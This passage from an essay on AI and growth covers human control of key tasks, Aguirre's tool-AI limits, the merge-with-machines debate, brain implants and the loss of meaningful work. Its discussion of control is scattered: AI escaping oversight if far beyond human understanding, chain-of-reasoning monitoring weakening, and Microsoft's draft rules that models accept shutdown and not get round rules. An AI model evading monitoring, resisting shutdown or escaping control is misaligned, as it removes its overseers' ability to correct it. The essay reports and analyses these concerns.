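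Keeping the key tasks for people would also make those people extraordinarily well paid, which matters for whether the arrangement would last. As output approaches the ceiling, nearly all income goes to the tasks that are still scarce. In the fivefold case, the kept tasks go from earning a fifth of the old output to earning almost all of an output five times as large, so their total pay rises nearly 25-fold. A milder version of this has already happened to radiologists. Jones notes in his slides that, because machines took over only part of the job, there are more radiologists and they earn more than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. If people kept the key tasks, any company that could get permission to use a machine instead would save a great deal of money.

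### Does deciding have to grow with the economy?

This assumes that a bigger economy needs proportionally more human decisions, which is doubtful. A company board may meet 12 times a year whether the company makes a thousand cars or a million. A parliament passes one budget a year whether the economy is small or large. In Restrepo's terms, such work would be supplementary, and people could keep it forever without slowing growth.

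However, people who make the same number of decisions in a much larger economy know less about each one. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. The chief executive would still sign the documents, but her staff would do nearly two years' work each week. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses humans across the board, doubts that she could keep up.

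People can therefore keep final authority with little loss of growth if they are content to set general rules and leave the rest to machines. If they want to understand and approve each important step, the ceiling on growth applies. Most proposals for human control don't make clear which of these they involve, and the difference in growth could be enormous.

### Critics who find the model too slow

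Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas the fastest path in Jones's newer simulations reaches 13%. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but human labour would no longer be one of them, and the exact value of σ would no longer matter.

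Jones's slides mention self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to get from a 2005 robot race to where they are now. This suggests that physical tasks may be slow to automate, though one slow technology can't show that the next will be slow. The speed of automation may not matter much here, because Bayesian Investor's forecast is about what machines will be able to do. Even if a robot can approve reactor designs, it doesn't raise the limit on growth in a country where it isn't allowed to.

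Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several criticisms that bear on kept tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, but real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they would earn the most. The model also has either a person or a machine doing each task, whereas people often work on a task with AI. If a judge with an AI assistant can hear three times as many cases just as well, then k and the ceiling both triple, although a person still decides every case.

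Coey's other suggestions help less. He proposes counting AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and allowing for AI that improves itself. Both changes would speed up the automated part of the economy, but if people have reserved the rest for themselves, the economy would only reach its ceiling sooner. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he offers no growth figures of his own.

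Helping people do the tasks they keep faster is the most promising way to raise the ceiling on growth without altering anyone, but it has a limit. As an AI assistant does more of a judge's reading, checking and drafting, her own contribution shrinks, and at some point she is only signing. The measured productivity of human judges would then be very high, but people could dispute whether humans were still deciding the cases.

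### Tool AI

Aguirre has the most detailed plan for having the benefits of AI while people stay in charge. He would have governments stop companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He argues that this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. Companies could still build systems with only one or two of these properties. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, is highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car is autonomous but also narrow. A very knowledgeable system that only answers questions is general and intelligent but passive. These are examples of tool AI, which serves human users without combining all three properties in one system.

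The plan has four main parts. Companies would have to report how much computation they use. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI system's output, starting at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which a system runs, starting at 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases their executives could face criminal charges. Regulators would license the more capable systems in tiers, and developers in the top tier would have to demonstrate safety before they built anything. The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Liability and licensing are meant to make companies avoid AGI until they can show that people would control it.

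*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, says we "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tool AI. Biologists and chemists with powerful tools could speed up medicine, and engineers could combine many limited systems into larger ones that people can follow. Humans would stay "deeply and centrally involved" and would not delegate the key decisions. The chapter says AI will probably still displace a great deal of labour over a period of years, and it suggests a basic income and more respect for work that needs a human being. Tool AI would therefore also change people's roles greatly.

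The plan would probably allow very high growth for a time. Narrow machines can drive, weld, mine and harvest, and a factory doesn't need one mind that can do everything. The speed cap is also loose. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain, a single system at the cap could match 100,000 brains, and the cap doesn't limit the number of systems. If tools did everything except the 20% of work that people kept, and the elasticity was one half, the economy could grow at 10% a year for about 17 years before it reached the fivefold ceiling. Explosive growth could not last a generation unless people kept a very small share of the work or became far more productive.

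One objection is that this gives up too much. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". The loss could be very large, since Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. Aguirre replies that humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. But people who died in the meantime would not benefit. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely AGI is to end in disaster, so someone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to reject the plan.

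Another objection is that the limits wouldn't hold, and Aguirre himself provides much of the evidence for it. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, after five years a developer could do under the cap what would take nearly a hundred times as much computation today. Aguirre accepts that a cap would not be useful for very long in that case. He also admits that a highly general and intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous. He answers that the plan would give governments time, and that they could tighten the rules as they learned more. Rival countries would also have to keep to the limits, which is a problem in itself.

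People might also give up control without anyone breaking a rule. Aguirre describes a future in which AI is so useful that people let it make most of their key decisions. A hospital that must have a doctor approve every treatment could find that its doctors agree with the machine 999 times in a thousand, and that the exceptions are usually the doctors' mistakes. The hospital would find it hard to keep paying for the approvals, especially because scarce human work would be expensive.

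### The argument over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued about this in public. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

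*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its story. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs a society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction matters a good deal for growth, because people who agree that humans must stay in charge may have very different economies in mind. Transport, medicine and construction include a great many life-critical tasks, such as driving. If people kept all of them, these tasks would make up a large share of output, and the ceiling on output would be low. If people kept only the work of governing, and this made up 2% of output, the ceiling at an elasticity of one half would be fifty times today's output. Growth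 of 30% a year could then last about 15 years.

Microsoft has gone further than most companies in writing down what human control would require. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that the company published in September for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing tasks. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide its model development from 2027.

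These rules would reduce output by different amounts. An off switch barely reduces output while nobody uses it. A model that stops whenever it meets a rule it can't satisfy has to wait for a person, and the more work such models do, the more people must be available to deal with the stoppages. The stoppages might be rare if the rules are well written. The draft is clear that Microsoft's models should give up output when it conflicts with control.

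### Three aims in tension

For a while, a society can grow very fast, keep people in charge of the key tasks, and leave human bodies and minds as they are now. In the 20% example, it can do all three for about six years at 30% growth or 17 years at 10%, and for much longer if the work of deciding doesn't have to grow with the economy. If that work does have to grow, a society that reaches the ceiling must give up one of the three.

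The society could accept slower growth. It would already be five times as rich, so this would not be a disaster, but every year it would have to turn down the very large gains from letting machines do the last tasks. It could instead hand those tasks to machines and keep growing, which would leave its people physically unchanged but no longer in charge. Or it could try to change its people so that they could think and work fast enough to keep making the decisions without slowing growth.

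## The argument that people must merge with machines to keep up

Supporters of the merge, whether by brain implant, uploading (copying a mind onto a computer) or close dependence on AI, usually present it as a necessity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines will soon think far faster and better than people.
2. People who can't keep up will lose their influence over events, and perhaps their safety.
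3. Tools that people work by hand and eye can't close the gap.
4. So people must join their minds to the machines.

The conclusion that people must merge with machines also depends on two assumptions, that merging would close the gap and that there is no way to hold the machines back instead.

### Altman, Musk and Buterin

Sam Altman wrote the best-known version of this argument, *The Merge*, in 2017, two years before he became chief executive of OpenAI. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he described, humanity serves as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades away. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then stops running.) Altman thought merging had already begun and probably couldn't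 be stopped.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink, worries more about AI leaving people behind than about a conflict with it. When he presented the company's work in 2019, he argued that even friendly AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them keep up. He sees the main obstacle as bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a computer each second. People take in information from a screen quickly but enter it slowly with their fingers. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) cites Musk's claim that biological intelligence will soon be less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth.

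Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, reached a similar view in a late 2023 essay. He thought that only a very powerful world government could stop every small group from experimenting, so somebody would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. He thought no group of humans using tools by hand could compete with it, and even if it was kind, they might end up as its pets. Buterin's first step would be interfaces that cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and, eventually, uploading. He also hoped that human feedback at every step of a decision would make an AI less likely to do something people didn't want.

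All three are arguments about safety and control. None depends on people needing to merge to earn a living, or on the economy needing merged people to grow. Income becomes relevant when people compete with each other. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, wrote in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that he expected people who merged to outcompete those who didn't, "perhaps comically so".

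### What people lose by falling behind

The claim that machines will think faster than people is the least controversial part of the argument. The consequences of that speed are harder to determine, because income, influence and safety don't all depend on it in the same way.

Income depends least on keeping up with machines. A retired dentist who owns shares in a robot factory doesn't have to understand the robots, and her dividend doesn't shrink because they think faster than she does. The same is true of the owners in the growth models described earlier. People who live on wages are more at risk if they fall behind, but in Restrepo's model enhancement would help them only for a while.

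Keeping up in influence is a different matter from keeping up in income. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (a Bulgarian version of his essay), imagines offering Americans a red button that can't be unpressed. If they press it, China leaps so far ahead that they can hardly follow the frontier of science or world politics, but they become richer than ever and may never need to work again. Klein thinks AI may offer everyone a similar bargain. Anyone who would refuse to press the button must care about something besides income. Buterin evidently does, since ForkLog (2026) reports that he rules out a future in which everyone is "retired".

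Ball describes how owners might come to accept the bargain without anyone offering it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture in which he spoke for himself, not the company, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. They might still live very well on the proceeds. But if every firm did this, the market might gradually come to serve machines more than people.

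At that point, income and safety would depend on influence after all. The dentist's shares have value because courts enforce her claim to the profits. If machines ran both the factory and the courts, she would have to hope they kept respecting that claim. So slow thinkers can be rich, but they may not be able to protect their wealth if nobody on their side understands what is going on.

### How far tools could go

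People may not need anything more than better tools. Ball expects that everyone will eventually have the equivalent of a company of a thousand AI employees, and a chief executive doesn't have to think as fast as a thousand people combined. He also points out that writing profoundly changed human thought without surgery, and suggests that a breakthrough in the design of screens and menus might be enough. Buterin has also put more weight on tools recently, and in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026) he wants AI to be a "bicycle for the mind".

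Tools work best where checking is much easier than doing. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check, so a slow person can safely use a very fast solver. A trade treaty is harder to check, because reading it may take a week and the reader may still miss the clause that matters. A second AI could look for such clauses, but then the person has to know whether to trust that AI.

Checking models may also get harder for a reason that has little to do with speed. Developers can now monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. A brain implant wouldn't let a person read unwritten reasoning, so the remedy would have to come from research into how the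 models work.

With tools, people can probably stay in charge of general aims and anything that is easy to check. They are less likely to be able to follow each important step, so merging would have to make that possible.

### What brain-computer interfaces can do now

A brain-computer interface picks up signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a machine. Neuralink's is surgically implanted, with electrodes in the brain. The company reported that 12 people had received one by September 2025, and that its trials had 21 participants by January 2026. University groups have implanted similar devices in dozens of other people. According to Infobae's *La startup de Sam Altman que compite con Neuralink recibe millonaria inversión* (2026), Neuralink's first trials were for people with severe paralysis.

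The devices restored part of what these patients had lost, which is remarkable, but they did not make them faster than a healthy person using a mouse or speaking. In May 2024 Neuralink reported that its first user had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the test measures how fast and accurately a user selects squares on a grid. *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reports that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute by trying to say them, though the computer got about one word in four wrong when she could use a large vocabulary. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

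According to the Ukrainian news report *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* (UNIAN), Neuralink began a trial in October 2025 of turning thoughts into text and wants to give implants to healthy people by 2030. Altman has co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the startup's long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Merge Labs raised about $250 million in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI, at a valuation Infobae reports as $850 million.

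Merge Labs wants to avoid implants in brain tissue. It plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound (quoted in Rienzo 2026, *Merge Labs*). UNIAN points out that a commercial product could be years or even decades away. Altman has said that he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head, though he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

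Merging with machines would be a much smaller step if people could take the device off. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes work at the start-up Conduit on a headband that turns thoughts into text. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs this way. Her argument is about ease of use, not survival. She imagines a morning at work in 2027 when an AI agent has been running for more than a day. She glances at its charts for ten seconds, and the band turns her vague dissatisfaction into instructions. The band would be very convenient, but she still wouldn't be keeping pace with the agent, which does a day's work for every few seconds of her attention.

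### Ten bits a second

More bandwidth between people and machines would help only if people had more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. One of their examples is a very good typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. They find similar rates for people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded or play fast video games.

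Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second no matter how many electrodes he had, and that he might as well use a telephone. If they are right, thinking is the slow part, and fingers are already nearly fast enough to keep up with it.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, object in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the figure counts only deliberate choices. A person walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it, and the brain has to process far more than 10 bits a second to do that. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of the whole brain. It does less to support the case for merging with machines, because people who want to stay in charge of an economy need to deliberate faster, and the processing that keeps them balanced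 doesn't help them do that.

Ball's essay contains a better reply. He suggests that an AI with access to brain data could pick up connections between ideas that a person was only half aware of, and use them to write the essay the person had in mind. Such an interface would get more out of the brain than the person could deliberately express. However, the person would still have to read the essay at the usual speed to check whether it said what they meant.

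A faster connection to machines might not speed people up much. Suppose a manager thinks about a decision for 55 seconds and types it in five. Making the typing instantaneous would speed her up by 9%. In the 55 seconds she would still need, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster could do as much thinking as she does in more than 15 hours.

### The slow half of a joined system

To keep pace, then, people would have to speed up thinking itself, and do so more than once. If machines doubled in speed every two years, a treatment that made people think ten times faster would offset less than seven years of machine progress. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Buterin notes that if all AIs grow exponentially, their relative power stays the same, but if growth itself accelerates, even a small lead widens. The same would apply to people trying to keep up with AI, who would have to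 keep upgrading themselves at least as fast as the machines improved.

A joined system could also work better without its human part. Chess is a small precedent. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament for teams of people and machines, ahead of several grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Ball's imagined firm likewise beats human competitors even when they use AI.

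The human half might last longer if it had something the machine lacked. Ball suggests tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say why. Only an AI joined to her brain could use that sense. But if the AI could read her tacit knowledge, it could presumably also learn it, and then it would no longer need her. Her employer would have a reason to keep her in the system only if her judgement kept changing in ways the AI couldn't predict.

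Uploading would remove the slow biological part. An uploaded mind could in principle run a thousand times faster, though nobody has come close to copying a human brain. But the minds that kept up would no longer be biological humans, and society would have a new population as well as faster decision-makers. Wiblin suspects that merging is a vain hope. Its supporters face a trade-off, because a merge deep enough to make people fast may not preserve much of the people it was supposed to protect, while a lighter one would leave them recognisably human but slow.

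The loosest kind of merge, close dependence on AI, doesn't help people keep up either. In 2017 Altman argued that the merge had already begun, citing as evidence that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. If he was right, the merge began with people losing control. The Nation's writer, a critic of merging, asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used AI to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. This is weak evidence of how many had done it, since a few notorious cases could account for all the hands. But a student who hands in an AI-generated essay gets it done faster without learning to think any faster.

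Implants could make the loss of control worse. A device that can write to the brain as well as read from it would give its maker, or a hacker, influence over the user that no phone gives. Buterin therefore wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development, and Ball wants better legal protection for data about what goes on in people's minds.

### When other people enhance themselves

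An enhancement that didn't let people keep up with machines could still help them get ahead of each other. Suppose two tax advisers share £100,000 of work a year equally, and a brain interface costs £10,000 a year. If only one of them has it, she wins £80,000 of the work and keeps £70,000, while her rival gets £20,000. If both have it, they share the work equally again and keep £40,000 each. Each is better off buying the interface whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up £10,000 worse off than if neither had.

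Nobody has forced the advisers, but it would be odd to call the result their choice. The example leaves out the customers, who may get better advice. Both advisers could also end up richer if the interface created enough new work. The pressure would then do less harm, but it would be just as hard to resist.

Ball, who generally trusts people to make their own decisions about merging, says this worries him most. He wants people to be able to opt out for medical, family or religious reasons, but he doubts the market would allow it and thinks governments would have to protect them. A law could forbid employers to require an implant, much as they may not require a particular religion, but it would be harder to stop customers from preferring advisers whose implants make them faster. The Nation quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil as saying that people who decline to upgrade "won't be around for very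 long to influence the debate".

The Nation also asks who would be allowed to merge, and predicts that the very rich would keep the best enhancements for themselves. In that case, some people would feel compelled to enhance themselves while others couldn't afford to.

Job-market pressure to merge with machines would probably be strongest during the transition to full automation. Once an AI prepares tax returns more cheaply than any human tax adviser can, even one with a brain-computer interface, getting an interface no longer brings an adviser more business. If unaltered people then had a secure income from the machines, they could refuse enhancement without becoming poor. They might still feel pressure from rivalry over status or political power, which would continue even after machines did all the work.

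### Limiting the machines instead

People don't need to merge with machines for the economy to grow very fast, since machines can supply that growth without faster humans. The argument for merging applies to people who want to keep detailed control during such growth. Even they would have another option if somebody could hold the machines back.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even an AI with exactly the aims its makers intended could escape control if it was too far beyond human understanding. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that this is "not a natural position for me to be excited about". In 2017, by contrast, he thought the process probably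 couldn't be stopped.

Ball has moved in the same direction. He was deeply sceptical of regulation in 2024, but The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that in his lecture he called for clearer constraints on AI and for not building the systems most likely to end human primacy.

The proposal is still vague. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but doesn't explain how to use that score to compare models with people. OpenAI also says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which suggests why one company would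 find it hard to keep to a limit alone.

Merging with machines could still play a small role in this plan, because the limits on AI could loosen "as human capabilities grow" as well as when safety methods improve. Suppose companies agreed that an AI could be at most ten times as capable as people, on an agreed measure. An implant that doubled human ability would then double the capability allowed for AI, and the economy could grow faster. In that case, altering people would raise growth only because a rule meant to keep them in control tied the limit on AI to human ability.

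## What happens to people's sense of themselves when their work is not needed

Most people don't run companies or design AI, so they may never have to decide whether to keep pace with machines. Full automation would affect them more directly, because nobody would need their work. A society could avoid this only by accepting a limit on growth. Whether people would see themselves differently as a result is less certain, and the evidence is mostly indirect.

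### What people get from being needed

Besides pay, a bus driver's job gives her somewhere to be at six in the morning, colleagues who notice when she is ill, and an answer when strangers ask what she does. She also knows that if all the drivers stayed at home, half the town couldn't get to work. Restrepo ends his paper on growth after AGI by discussing the loss of this knowledge. He says work has given people both an income and the recognition that their efforts made society better off. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation their absence would hardly affect it.

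In Restrepo's model, losing half the workers after full automation would reduce output by roughly half of labour's share of income. If that share had fallen to 7.4%, output would drop by 3.7%, and an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the difference in less than two months. The driver's children would still miss her, but Restrepo's point concerns only what people do for the wider economy.

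The economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit of Anthropic worry more about people losing their rank than their usefulness. In their 2025 essay *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human*, they expect AI to bring great prosperity and a crisis over what being human means. People will have to live meaningful lives without being the most intelligent or capable beings around, and without letting AI demoralise them. AI could demoralise even a professor who keeps her post. But most people already know someone much cleverer than they are and don't find life pointless, so the loss may be worst for those whose self-respect depends on being exceptional.

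The philosopher Dan Williams expects AI to weaken people's need for each other. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* argues, in what he calls a speculative story, that the largest effects will come from tools that serve human interests too well, rather than from machines that turn against people. Suppose a man moves to a new town. He might need a neighbour to lend him a ladder, a colleague to explain how the office works and a friend to listen when things go badly. If a machine does all of this better, he gains each time, but he has less reason to know anybody, and the neighbour has one fewer person who needs him.

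Some ties would survive, because people don't love their friends only for their services. But many friendships begin with a practical need, and people can drift apart even without advanced AI. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, with most of the drop coming before the pandemic.

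Work could also lose some of its meaning while people still have their jobs. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who care about producing something useful and about the difference they personally make. Suppose a translator's version of a novel is worth 10 to its readers, and without her they would have had a clumsy version worth 3, so she makes a difference of 7. If a machine could produce a version worth 9, her difference falls to 1, even if nobody uses the machine and her translation is as good as before. In Gans's model, the publisher may then have to pay her more to keep doing the job, which could make the machine worth buying when it wasn't before.

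Gans's model doesn't measure how much meaning workers actually lose. The nearest data come from a study of robots in 20 European countries, described in SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026). Robot use rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, and the researchers linked this to a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found their job. That is a small fall for such a large increase in robots, but employers still needed most of these workers.

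### How news of AI changes ideas of what is human

People may also change their idea of what makes them human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments on this by the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed ten human attributes that AI shares, such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large gap on the others.

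Santoro and Monin then had half of a group of about 800 people read an article about the AI revolution and the other half read one about trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The researchers called this the "AI effect" and found it again when they merely told people that AI was improving.

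Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to rate logic and language lower, but readers only rated attributes such as love and humour higher. Their idea of a human being had therefore changed more in emphasis than in content. The experiments measured ratings just after reading, so the effect may not last. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they collected the data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. Some of the ten distinctive attributes, such as humour, also look less distinctive now that chatbots can write decent jokes.

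Hearing about clever machines may lead people to value human warmth, but contact with machines that seem to have feelings may lead them to value other people less. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people credit machines with a humanlike mind when the machines show social and emotional skill, and that this leads them to see real people, particularly employees, as less human.

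Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 301 technology experts about the next ten years. About 61% predicted deep or revolutionary change in how people think and behave. When the centre asked how AI might change "the essence of being human", 50% expected about as much good as harm, 23% mostly harm, 16% mostly good, and 6% little or no change. The experts expected mostly harm to nine of twelve traits, including people's sense of identity and purpose. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity.

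In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Poll* (2025), 42% of the 1,005 American adults surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good to people's identity, meaning and purpose by 2035, while only 9% expected more good than harm.

These figures are weak evidence about what will happen. The centre chose the experts itself, and its question about the essence of being human covered how people act, what they value, how they live and how they see themselves, so almost any social change would count as a yes. One of the experts, Daniel Schiff, predicted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part I Continued* that much of human psychology would stay "fundamentally the same", including boredom, greed, loyalty and falling in love. He made an exception for AI so advanced that it led people to change their genes or merge with machines.

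### Money, meaning and the loss of a job

If growth made everyone much richer, people would probably be more satisfied with their lives. Stevenson shows that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, both within countries and between them, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds about as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. She finds no income at which the gains clearly stop.

When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. Other researchers found that this difference disappears after accounting for religion, so wealth itself may do no harm. In Japan, richer people report slightly more *ikigai*, a word for what makes life worth living, but volunteering and taking part in the community matter much more. Stevenson concludes that people can't count on higher incomes to protect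 them from a loss of purpose. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) similarly argues that a cure for cancer would be a huge benefit, but people who fear losing their agency and purpose would still have that fear.

Losing a job can do people serious harm. Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* cites research by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, who followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania through the lay-offs of the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs. Some of that harm must have come from losing money, but the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey writes in *¿La IA traerá abundancia sin sentido?* that unemployment damages mental health even when the lost income is fully replaced.

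An experiment in the refugee camps of Bangladesh separated the effects of work from those of money more cleanly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some of their 745 participants paid work, gave others the same amount in cash, and gave the rest neither. Work improved psychological well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working without pay.

Other people do well when their work ends. Stevenson cites a study in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose on retiring. She told the Ford School, where she teaches, that most American workers don't get meaning from their work, and that purpose comes more from ties to other people. SmarterArticles reports a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, in which one in five said they would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.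 This partly supports her, since most people didn't rule out leaving.

People may also value a job for social ties that don't depend on the task itself. In Fortune (2026), the former OpenAI executive Zack Kass describes talking to union workers who were protesting against automation. Five told him they could find a good job elsewhere. They most feared losing the community around the job, which in several cases their fathers or grandfathers had belonged to. This is only an anecdote, but neither a new job nor money would have given these men what they wanted.

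Receiving money without losing a job has milder effects. David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners worked only slightly less, earning roughly $1,100 less a year for every $100,000 won. In related research, winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Marinescu is less hopeful about regular payments. She cites a trial in which researchers gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients' mental health improved in the first year, but the gain had faded by the second.

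None of these groups lived in a world where nobody's work was needed. The table compares them with such a world.

| Group | Had they lost their work? | Was their income secure? | Were most people around them working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid-off workers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retired people | Yes | Usually | Yes, but few of their own age |
| Lottery winners | Only if they chose to stop | Yes | Yes |
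| People in the cash trial | Only if they chose to stop | Partly, for three years | Yes |
| Refugees before the experiment | Most had little chance to work | No | No |
| People after full automation | Yes | Depends on who owns the machines | No |

Retired people are probably the best comparison, since they have an income and friends who have also stopped working. If full automation felt like retirement, many people would enjoy it, especially those with dull or painful jobs. But a retired nurse can look back on thirty years of caring for patients, and her younger neighbours respect her for that work. Someone born after full automation would have no such career to remember.

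The studies of job loss may overstate how much people would suffer if nobody's work were needed, because part of the harm comes from being out of work when other people aren't. A man who is the only one on his street without a job may feel ashamed, and he might feel much less ashamed if none of his neighbors had one either. The refugee experiment is a reason not to rely on this too much, since few people in the camps had jobs and they still wanted to work. But they were also poor and confined, so it is hard to know how much they would have wanted to work if they had been rich and free to travel.

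### Change through using AI

AI could also change people through daily use, whether or not it takes their jobs. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compares AI to writing. Before writing, people couldn't look back over their earlier thoughts, so they could hardly follow a long chain of reasoning. Writing made this possible, although its inventors can't have foreseen it. Ball expects AI to let people think at a higher level of abstraction, but he admits that nobody knows exactly what that means.

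Learning to read also changes the brain physically. Baillie Gifford (2026), an investment firm, describes how the connection between the brain's two halves thickens, and how an area that evolved to recognise faces comes to recognise letters. This happens without any change in people's genes. Over the past two hundred years, the share of the world's adults who can read has risen from 12% to 87%, and few people would say that the newly literate lost their identity.

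The comparison has a weakness, because a person who writes an argument down still has to think it through, whereas AI can do the thinking for her. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in 2023 with nearly a thousand school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop.

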